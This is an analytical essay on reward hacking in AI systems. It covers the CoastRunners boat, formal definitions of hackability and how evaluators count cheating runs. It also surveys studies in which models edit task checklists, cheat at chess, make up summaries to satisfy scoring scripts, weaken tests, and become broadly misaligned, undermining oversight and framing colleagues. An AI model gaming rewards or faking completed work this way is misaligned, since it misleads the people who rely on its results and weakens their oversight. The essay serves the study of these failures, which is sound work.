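OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning system that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward function because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced.

The system instead learned to steer the boat into a lagoon and turn in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's account, in which the boat repeatedly catches fire, crashes into other boats and goes the wrong way round the track. The system scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

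Google DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as a failure of reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding a system for steps along the way, because rewards for the final outcome alone may be too rare to learn from. Shaping can change which policy is best, but "potential-based" rewards avoid this. They assign each situation a number, its potential, then add reward when the potential rises and subtract it when the potential falls. A boat that moves from a potential of 3 to 5 gains 2 points and loses them if it drifts back. Leaving aside discounting, any loop that ends where it started therefore gives a net reward of zero, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap and never subtracted any.

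This explanation fits fairly well, although the points for the targets were part of the original game and OpenAI had not added them to help the system learn. The scoring had presumably worked well enough for human players, who know that a boat race has a finish. The layout of the course also mattered because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the system would probably not have learned to go in circles without the lagoon.

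### When a reward function is hackable

The circling is a reward exploit, since the designers wanted the boat to race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when such exploits are possible. They compare a true reward function, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which the training algorithm uses. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

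J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) is the total under the other. In other words, one reward function ranks π′ above π, and the other ranks them the opposite way.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the boat.

| Policy | Points (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the race | 1,000 | 1 |
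| Circling in the lagoon | 1,200 | 0 |

Suppose circling has a true value of 0 and earns 1,200 points, while finishing has a true value of 1 and earns 1,000 points. True value and points then form a hackable pair, because circling earns more points than finishing but has a lower true value.

Awarding 1,300 points for finishing would rank it first in both columns, but the points could still rank other behaviour wrongly. Suppose that another boat finishes one race in ten and otherwise sits at the start and scores nothing. On average it gets 130 points and a true value of 0.1. The circling boat gets 1,200 points and a true value of 0, so it ranks higher on points despite its lower true value. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the system may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them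 gives every policy the same total.

The condition is easier to meet when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

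*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the condition as too restrictive and argues that a definition should apply only to reasonable proxies. If someone rewarded a boat for the exact opposite of what they wanted, it would race terribly, but it would be odd to call that hacking. The definition should also set a threshold for how bad the true result has to be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition formally. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

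Suppose the reference policy finishes six races in ten, which gives it a true value of 0.6. If finishing earns 1,000 points, the best policy by points is circling, which has a true value of 0, so the reward function is hackable. If finishing earns 1,300 points, the best policy is to finish, and the repair works. This test seems closer to what a designer needs to know. But Skalse and colleagues are stricter because training often stops short of the best policy. A boat could learn to circle and never discover that finishing earns more points.

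Under both definitions, whether something is an exploit depends on how the proxy differs from what the designers want, not on what the system is trying to do. The boat's circling can therefore count as an exploit whether or not the boat had a goal of its own.

### Telling a loophole from a solution

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues contrast move 37 with degenerate solutions such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. They want machine learning to produce brilliant surprises but not degenerate solutions, and they argue that a system must understand its user's intentions to tell the two apart. They propose that a separate program, called a reward model, learn what the user wants from the user's feedback. The reward model then supplies the rewards during the system's training, in place of a hand-written formula.

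The relevant intentions are the developers' general ones. DeepMind intended AlphaGo to win within the rules, and the shoulder hit on the fifth line served that end, although nobody there had intended that particular move. OpenAI's researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, and circling did not help it do so.

The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. Move 37 supports this assumption only if people wait until the end of the game to judge. Someone in the London office who rated the move as soon as it appeared might well have marked it down, but at the end of the game the same person could easily have seen who had won. Feedback on single steps can therefore discourage surprising steps that users would later be glad of. Waiting for the outcome avoids this, but few tasks outside games end as clearly as a game of Go.

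People can also misjudge outcomes. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects, and chose the clip that looked closer to success. The system learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A better understanding of people's intentions would not have corrected the mistake, because they knew what they wanted but misjudged whether the robot had done it.

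### Twenty-six anecdotes

*AI Finds A Way*, which appeared in August 2026, collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection has five overlapping categories:

- systems that outperform people, such as AlphaGo;
- exploits of a reward function or score, such as the circling boat;
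- exploits of flaws in the environment, such as bugs in a simulator;
- surprises from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks;
- scientific discoveries.

It is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues about programs that evolve their solutions. In one of the older anecdotes, a researcher selected simulated creatures for speed, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

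Dharna and colleagues claim that the same optimisation process leads to both breakthroughs and exploits. The best evidence in the collection is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that produced both. Like AlphaEvolve, it uses a language model to modify programs and an automatic test to choose among them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed a symmetry in the programs it found, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and obtained the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the problem's known bounds. But Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, reports that the system sometimes produced programs that attacked the test. One found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered it to make the task easier.

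Some results are hard to classify as either unexpected strategies or reward exploits. In another anecdote, a reinforcement learning system controlled the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. However, it used coils meant for another purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The strategy achieved what everyone wanted, but nobody had thought to include the strain in the reward function. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again. The team removed those coils from the system's control and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

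Rewarding novelty does not prevent exploits either. Peter Whidden trained a system to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had reached before. The system soon got out of the first room, but then stayed near animated water and flowers because their movement kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Novelty search had similar trouble once robots could leave Lehman and Stanley's maze.

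People remember and retell these stories because the results were surprising. The stories are good evidence that breakthroughs and exploits both occur in many kinds of system. But nobody counted the training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so the stories cannot show how often either occurs, which is more common, or whether exploits become more frequent as systems improve.

Dharna and colleagues suggest that foundation models "supercharge" exploits, but one of their anecdotes is more mixed. OpenAI trained a system first on videos of people playing *Minecraft* and then by reinforcement learning. It learned to use a glitch in the recipe menu to get the reward for crafting an item without crafting it. Another version, first trained on only the opening minutes of people's games, did not learn this. The researchers attributed the difference to this version's firmer grasp of basic crafting.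 If they are right, relevant human knowledge prevented an exploit in this case.

The claim about a single process is also an incomplete explanation. AlphaGo and the boat both learned from a score, but winning at Go was nearly all DeepMind wanted from AlphaGo, whereas points were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted from the boat. This may explain the difference in results better than anything in how the systems learned.

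### What the accounts say about three cases

A case of pure luck helps show how the accounts of creativity classify these behaviours. Suppose that early in training, when the boat's policy is still close to random, the boat hits a rock at an angle that the simulator handles wrongly. It flies over the course, lands beyond the finish and gets 1,000 points, but never does this again.

| | Livingston's minimal condition (MC) | Intentional agency condition | Product-first accounts | Tuning | Creative ability |
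|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Creative, if AlphaGo can use a move intentionally | Not creative, unless AlphaGo has conscious aims | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| Circling boat | Creative if its end is points, not if its end is to finish; also depends on whether it can act intentionally | Not creative, unless the system has conscious aims | Creative as a way to score, not as a way to race | Not a fluke, but creative only if the result is valuable | Probably not creative |
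| Glitch hit once by chance | Not creative | Not creative | Same as the circling boat | Not creative | Not creative |
| Whose end the verdict assumes | The system's | The system's, consciously held | The judges' | The judges'; the system needs none | The judges' for value, the system's for being goal-directed |

Under MC, whether AlphaGo qualifies depends on what "intentional" means. Livingston wrote his definitions for people, and if using a means intentionally requires conscious thought, AlphaGo does not qualify. It does if being goal-directed is enough, since it tends to win and adjusts its play to its opponent's moves.

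MC also credits only the first use of a means. AlphaGo may well have made shoulder hits on the fifth line in some of the huge number of games it played in training. If so, the creative action took place in training, just as Fosbury's took place years before his Olympic jump. Describing the means as that exact move in that exact position would avoid this. But positions in Go rarely recur after the opening, so nearly every good move in the middle of a game would then be a new means, which is the same problem as with Brumel's run-up.

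Whether the circling boat was creative under MC depends on what its end was. If its end was a high score, circling was a new and effective means to it, and the boat was creative for the same reason as Livingston's sadist, since MC does not require the end to be worth reaching. Circling failed completely as a means of finishing the race, but that was the researchers' end, and MC concerns the end of whoever performs the action. The trained policy may also have tended towards those three targets and not towards points in general, as the CoinRun system tended to run right. Circling would then still be an effective means, but to a narrower end.

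Judges who follow a product-first account need to know what task the product was for. Judges shown a film of the boat would presumably give it a low rating if they believed the task was to win a race, but they might be impressed if they believed it was to collect points. They would have no reason to treat the glitch differently from the circling, because a clip of either would show a boat scoring well by strange means. Someone whose job was to find bugs in the simulator might even prefer the glitch.

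Langland-Hassan's idea of tuning does separate the circling from the collision, because training explains why the boat circles but not why it once hit a rock at an unlucky angle. But if training reinforced the collision, as it reinforced the first lucky pull of the better lever, the boat might learn to hit the rock in every race, and its flight over the course would no longer be a fluke.

Training explains both the circling and move 37, so tuning alone does not distinguish them. Langland-Hassan also requires a creative product to be valuable, and this requirement gives people a reason to rank the move above the circling. The audience judges that value, as it does on a product-first account.

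The boat rates low on the ability account for another reason. A creative ability has to produce new things repeatedly, and the trained boat only repeats one loop. AlphaGo faces new positions in every game and regularly finds good moves in them. Someone could reply that the ability belongs to the training process and not to the trained policy, since the same learning algorithm, applied to a different game, might find a different exploit or a brilliant strategy. This seems reasonable, but it makes the training process creative instead of the boat, and the circling becomes one of that process's products. It would also mean that the process that trained the boat arguably has the same ability as the process that trained AlphaGo.

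Whether a strategy is an exploit is a separate question from whether it is creative. Circling differs from move 37 mainly in what people wanted, and it differs from the glitch in how it came about. A clever exploit can be creative on several of these accounts, just as a clever fraud can.

### How to count cheating

These distinctions also affect measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises what a model can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated in some runs. The estimated time horizon varied greatly depending on whether METR counted those runs as failures, discarded them or counted them as successes.

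An invented example shows why the choice can matter so much. A model attempts tasks of three lengths, with 100 runs at each length, and cheats more often on the longer ones.

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Other failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
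| 16 hours | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The same model behaviour gives different time horizons depending on how the evaluators classify cheating. If they count it as failure, the horizon is 4 hours. If they discard the runs with cheating, the success rate falls to 50 per cent at a task length between 4 and 16 hours, or at roughly 9 hours if it falls steadily with each doubling of task length. If they count cheating as success, the rate never drops to 50 per cent, and the tests show only that the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

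Whether evaluators count cheating as success or failure depends on whether they judge a run by its score or by what they wanted the model to do. Counting it as failure is better for someone who wants to hand work to the model, since a task the model only appeared to complete still needs doing. But this may underestimate what the model could do honestly, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

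Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as it did in the rest. If the model tends to cheat when an honest attempt is going badly, that assumption is doubtful and the estimate would be too high. Discarding the runs also removes the information that someone worried about exploits would most want. In the example, the model cheated in 5 per cent of the one-hour runs and 50 per cent of the sixteen-hour runs, and none of the three time horizons would show this.

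## Whether sought exploits differ in behaviour from accidental ones

We cannot tell from how often a model cheats whether it was looking for a way to cheat. It might have stumbled on an exploit while doing something else, or repeated a trick that training had reinforced. If seeking an exploit differs from stumbling on one, a model that seeks exploits should respond differently to a change in circumstances than one that stumbles on them.

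If the imagined boat that scored by hitting a rock and flying over the course was seeking points, we would expect it to hit the rock again in later races. It should try something else if the developers repaired the rock, and stop hitting the rock if finishing no longer earned points. We would expect none of this from a boat that hit the rock by chance. But training may also have made the collision a habit, which can look like seeking points until the rock or the scoring changes.

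| Test, without further training | Chance exploit | Reinforced habit | Sought exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the situation | Happens again only as often as chance predicts | Happens again often | Happens again often |
| Close the route | Nothing replaces it | The system keeps trying the closed route | The system finds another route, if it can |
| Remove the payoff | No change | The system carries on | The system stops, if it can tell |

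### What the tests can show

The easiest test is to repeat the situation and see whether the exploit recurs, which can rule out a fluke. The result has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, because an exploit that happens by chance in 1 per cent of races will still happen about ten times in a thousand races. The test cannot show whether the system is seeking the exploit or repeating it out of habit.

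Developers can test whether a system sought an exploit by closing it and watching what the system does next. If ramming a rock no longer earned points, a boat acting from habit would keep ramming it, while a boat seeking points might find another way to score, such as going through a gap in a fence. Failing to find another exploit is only weak evidence of habit, because there may not be one, or the boat may be unable to find it. Finding one is stronger evidence that the boat was seeking points, provided that the second exploit is new to the system and not another trick from its training. The developers must also not retrain the policy during the test, because the training algorithm would reinforce whatever scored well next, and the result would then reflect the algorithm rather than the policy being tested.

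Removing the payoff is a useful test only if the system can detect the change. A boat whose input includes the course but not the points would continue the exploit even if it had been seeking points. An experimenter can tell a language model that nobody will score its work, but that sentence may change more than the payoff, as in the GPT-4 trials. If the model then stops exploiting tests, it might still have learned a more complicated habit of exploiting them only when the prompt mentions a score. No single result rules this out, but it becomes less plausible as the model adapts to more kinds of change that its training did not include.

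### Search compared with luck

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough comparison of sought and accidental exploits. The researchers gave OpenAI models a checklist of research tasks that there was no longer time to finish. A model could score highly only by editing the checklist to make the tasks look done. GPT-4o mini never did so in 10,000 separate attempts. The researchers then showed it its low score after each attempt, asked it to reflect on how to improve, and let it try again. With this feedback, it edited the checklist in 2 per cent of 512 runs, and more capable models did so in up to 97 per cent.

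Extra attempts alone would not explain the rise. GPT-4o mini failed all 10,000 single attempts, so its chance of success on each was very probably below 0.03 per cent, and ten independent attempts would have succeeded in less than 0.3 per cent of runs. Feedback helped it find something it would hardly ever have found by luck. However, the researchers had asked it to improve its score, and no honest answer could do that.

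Similarly, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Looking for exploits evidently helps, but here too people asked the models to look.

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) is better evidence about what models do without being asked. Researchers told language models to beat a chess program. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often cheated without further prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The second result is a version of the closed-route test in which the honest route is closed. It suggests that these models cheated as a substitute for playing well, and so as a means of winning. But they may also have taken the researchers'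 statement as a request to do something other than play normally.

### Exploits that take several steps

Some exploits work only as a sequence of steps, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, a system takes one unwanted action that earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what he wants to hear and he rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the system follows an unwanted strategy in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the total reward. A step ends when the system gets a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account.

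In one experiment, a simulated agent learned to block a camera that its reward depended on, and then scored twice where it should have scored once. Suppose that an agent moving at random blocks the camera in 1 per cent of games and moves a second block to the target in 1 per cent. If the two events were independent, both would happen in about one game in 10,000, so an agent that does both in most games is very unlikely to be doing so by chance. Blocking the camera also gains the agent nothing except the chance to score again, so the two actions are related as a means is to an end.

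This suggests that the agent has a goal but does not prove it, because reinforcement learning can produce the same sequence without any plan in the policy. The training algorithm credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the agent becomes more likely to block the camera if points usually follow. It might then run through the steps as a fixed routine. In CoastRunners, a real case, the boat needed many steps to keep scoring because it had to steer between three targets, but nobody has shown that it was doing more than repeating a loop. One could test the agent with the camera by removing the second block. If it blocks the camera only in order to score twice, it should then stop blocking it.

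Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method, also called MONA, that removes the incentive for such sequences. In place of the discounted sum of all rewards, MONA uses only

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. Suppose that blocking the camera earns nothing now but leads to 2 points, while scoring honestly earns 1 point at once. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training prefers blocking, by 2 to 1. Under MONA the later points do not count, so blocking earns 0 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no good reason for covering a camera will give none.

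In another experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass them. The version trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

Both experiments apply the payoff test to training instead of to the finished system. The preparatory step disappeared when later rewards stopped counting, so those rewards explain why ordinary training retained it. This does not show whether the trained system aimed at them. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. For example, language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, but they write coherent paragraphs.

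The method could also prevent discoveries that people would welcome. A system trained to do only what an overseer approves in advance would have been unlikely to learn move 37.

### Eight opportunities to cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to find out how often models exploit a task when they have the chance.

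| Setting | What counted as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out a link for rating the service more often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different email assistant more often than one that recommends a different Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
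| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Picking a harmful or unwanted action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

Every model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking now matters less than what raised and lowered the exploit rates.

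Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised exploit rates in four pairs of openly available models. The version with this training exploited the settings 32 to 170 per cent more often than the earlier version. The relative increase averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned particular tricks there. But exploits also increased outside coding, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of tricks. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since several of the earlier models could hardly get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

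The researchers also varied how much a model could reason before acting. They expected more reasoning to reduce exploits if exploits were "instinctual" and to increase them if they were purposeful. All six models with adjustable reasoning cheated more with high reasoning than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, which fits the instinctual explanation. The results do not clearly favour either explanation, and even a clear increase could mean only that longer reasoning helps a model notice an opportunity to cheat.

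Two of the settings include the payoff test. In customer service, a model has a reason to leave out the feedback link only if it expects a bad rating. If it leaves out the link with 30 per cent of rude customers and 10 per cent of friendly ones, its exploit rate is the difference, 20 per cent. The email setting uses a similar comparison. This is better than counting missing links, because it allows for ordinary forgetfulness. But a tactful person might also hesitate to ask a furious customer for feedback, whatever the rating would be. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also count any negative difference as zero, so a model that treated both groups alike would still tend to get a small positive rate from random variation.

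In the data entry setting, an instruction to skip any task that turned out to be impossible reduced the rate of made-up summaries to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 per cent. The standard scoring script gave no credit unless there was an answer for every file, so the models that skipped one apparently gave up a high score to follow the instruction. That is hard to explain if they were seeking the score above all else. When they made up summaries, they may have been trying to do as they were asked, and nobody had told them what else to do with an impossible task.

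Explicitly forbidding the relevant exploit also lowered the exploit rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but made less difference to the coding problems. The sales result is partly due to the wording of the original prompt, which made the quota the "top priority" and told the model only to "avoid" large discounts. A human salesperson might also read that as leaving room for exceptions.

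### How learned exploits spread

Learning an exploit can also affect behaviour in situations where the exploit is of no use. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit coding tasks became more widely misaligned, acting against what their developers and users wanted. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine human oversight, although the training had rewarded only coding.

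*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the exploits, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Anthropic describes inoculation prompting as asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then using the model without that request. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a milder prompt that described exploits as acceptable. Their models still learned to exploit the tasks but did not develop the wider misalignment.

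Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They then tested the models for misalignment in unrelated situations, such as one where the model could gain by falsely accusing a colleague of misconduct. Misalignment rose as the models began to exploit the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompt included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models learned the exploits but scored about as well on alignment as models that had not learned them.

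Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, had less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Several open models reliably learned exploits, but the wider effects varied a great deal. One small model framed its colleague in 65 per cent of trials but showed misalignment no more than 5.5 per cent of the time on three other tests. In their version, a prompt asking the model to hack produced the most misalignment on average, although they agree that the margins of error are too wide to conclude much from this.

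### Whether permission changes what a model learns

Perhaps a model that exploits tests against its instructions learns to cheat, while one that has permission learns only to do what its instructions allow, because the same act means something different in each case. Similarly, if two children get into the habit of eating biscuits before dinner, one with permission and the other in secret, only the second may also learn to break rules without being caught.

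One of at least two other explanations is that training links the bad behaviour to the prompt. If the sentence about permission appears in every training example, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees that sentence, and will then look well behaved in any test that leaves it out. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have this effect. Rewording the inoculation prompts during training weakened the link, and more of the unwanted behaviour then appeared. They could not determine how much of the benefit of inoculation prompting this link explains, and the amount seems to depend heavily on the set-up. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that common remedies can hide misalignment, which then appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

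The inoculation prompt probably does more than act as a trigger for misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection also remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If the prompt were only a trigger, its presence should have brought the misalignment back in full.

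The other explanation is that if the prompt already makes a model cheat, training does not need to reinforce cheating much, so it is less likely to strengthen whatever in the model produces cheating in general. A researcher who worked on *Inoculation prompting*, a 2025 paper, wrote in an online discussion that they had first expected the method to work by making the exploit consistent with the instructions. They had come to think that it works by keeping training from strengthening a "reward hacking persona".

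The companion paper *Inoculation Prompting* has an example that fits this explanation well. The answers in its training data were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English. Speaking Spanish is not a misdeed, so the method can work without any idea of permission. The prompt's wording still matters, but possibly only because of the behaviour it produces during training.

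Jose and Stastny tested more directly whether a model's attitude to exploits matters. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model described exploits favourably, kept to this view when challenged, and rated its own exploits more highly. It nevertheless became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, which is evidence against the idea that a model's professed view of exploits determines what it learns from them. On a combined scale where higher is worse, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

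Jose and Stastny had more success with another set of documents, which associated exploits with consequentialist ethics, the view that acts should be judged by their results. The model did not strongly associate the two before, but after learning exploits it gave consequentialist reasons more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but not undo the existing one between exploits and bad behaviour, and may even strengthen it.

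This counts against the view that what a model says about exploits protects it. The model may still have a deeper attitude that its statements do not reflect, but we would need another way to find out what that attitude is. The experiment also used only one model, and far less text than developers use to train a model's character.

In all of these experiments, training reinforced the exploits, and the researchers varied only how the model had learned to regard them. They did not compare a model that searched for an exploit with one that found it by chance. A chance exploit that training does not reinforce does not change the policy, so it cannot spread in this way. If training does reinforce it, the wider effects may be the same however the model first found it.

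### What written reasoning reveals about aims

Reasoning models write out steps before they act, and these steps may give evidence of their aims. In the data entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that a file was empty, read the script that would score its work, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary in that format. Its reasoning connected the false summary to the score before it acted, so the reasoning is better evidence that the model sought the exploit than a later explanation would be.

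A lack of such reasoning does not show that an exploit was accidental. Golechha and colleagues found models that tried to solve a problem honestly in their written reasoning but then exploited the tests. This happened more often when training more strongly penalised departures from the original model's behaviour. The models produced these exploits too regularly for chance, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

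Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned the opportunities for cheating more often after reinforcement learning. They could not tell whether those models thought about cheating more or only wrote about it more. For most of the commercial models, they could see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Written reasoning is therefore most useful together with the other tests. For example, if a model writes that it is making up a summary to get the score, and that is its real reason, it should stop when making one up no longer affects the score.

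Investigators have also had to judge motives outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported the next month that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### How good the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

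Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk. The rating rests on the chess experiment and a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, which trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly open to exploits. The models then occasionally rewrote their own reward function. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues think the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions, since both studies used artificial ones.

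They had seven assessments of strategic deception, more than for any other property, but concluded that none of the studies adequately separated strategic reasoning from patterns learned in training. Telling a sought exploit from a habit poses the same difficulty. Only tests that change the route or the payoff are likely to help, not more examples of the same behaviour.

Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they did not rate Anthropic's experiments on exploits or the eight settings. The systems in their review are also at least a year old, and they caution against using weak evidence about those systems to rule out what more capable ones might do. The eight settings cover a wider range of situations than the chess study, but they are artificial, and a few models wrote that they might be in a test.
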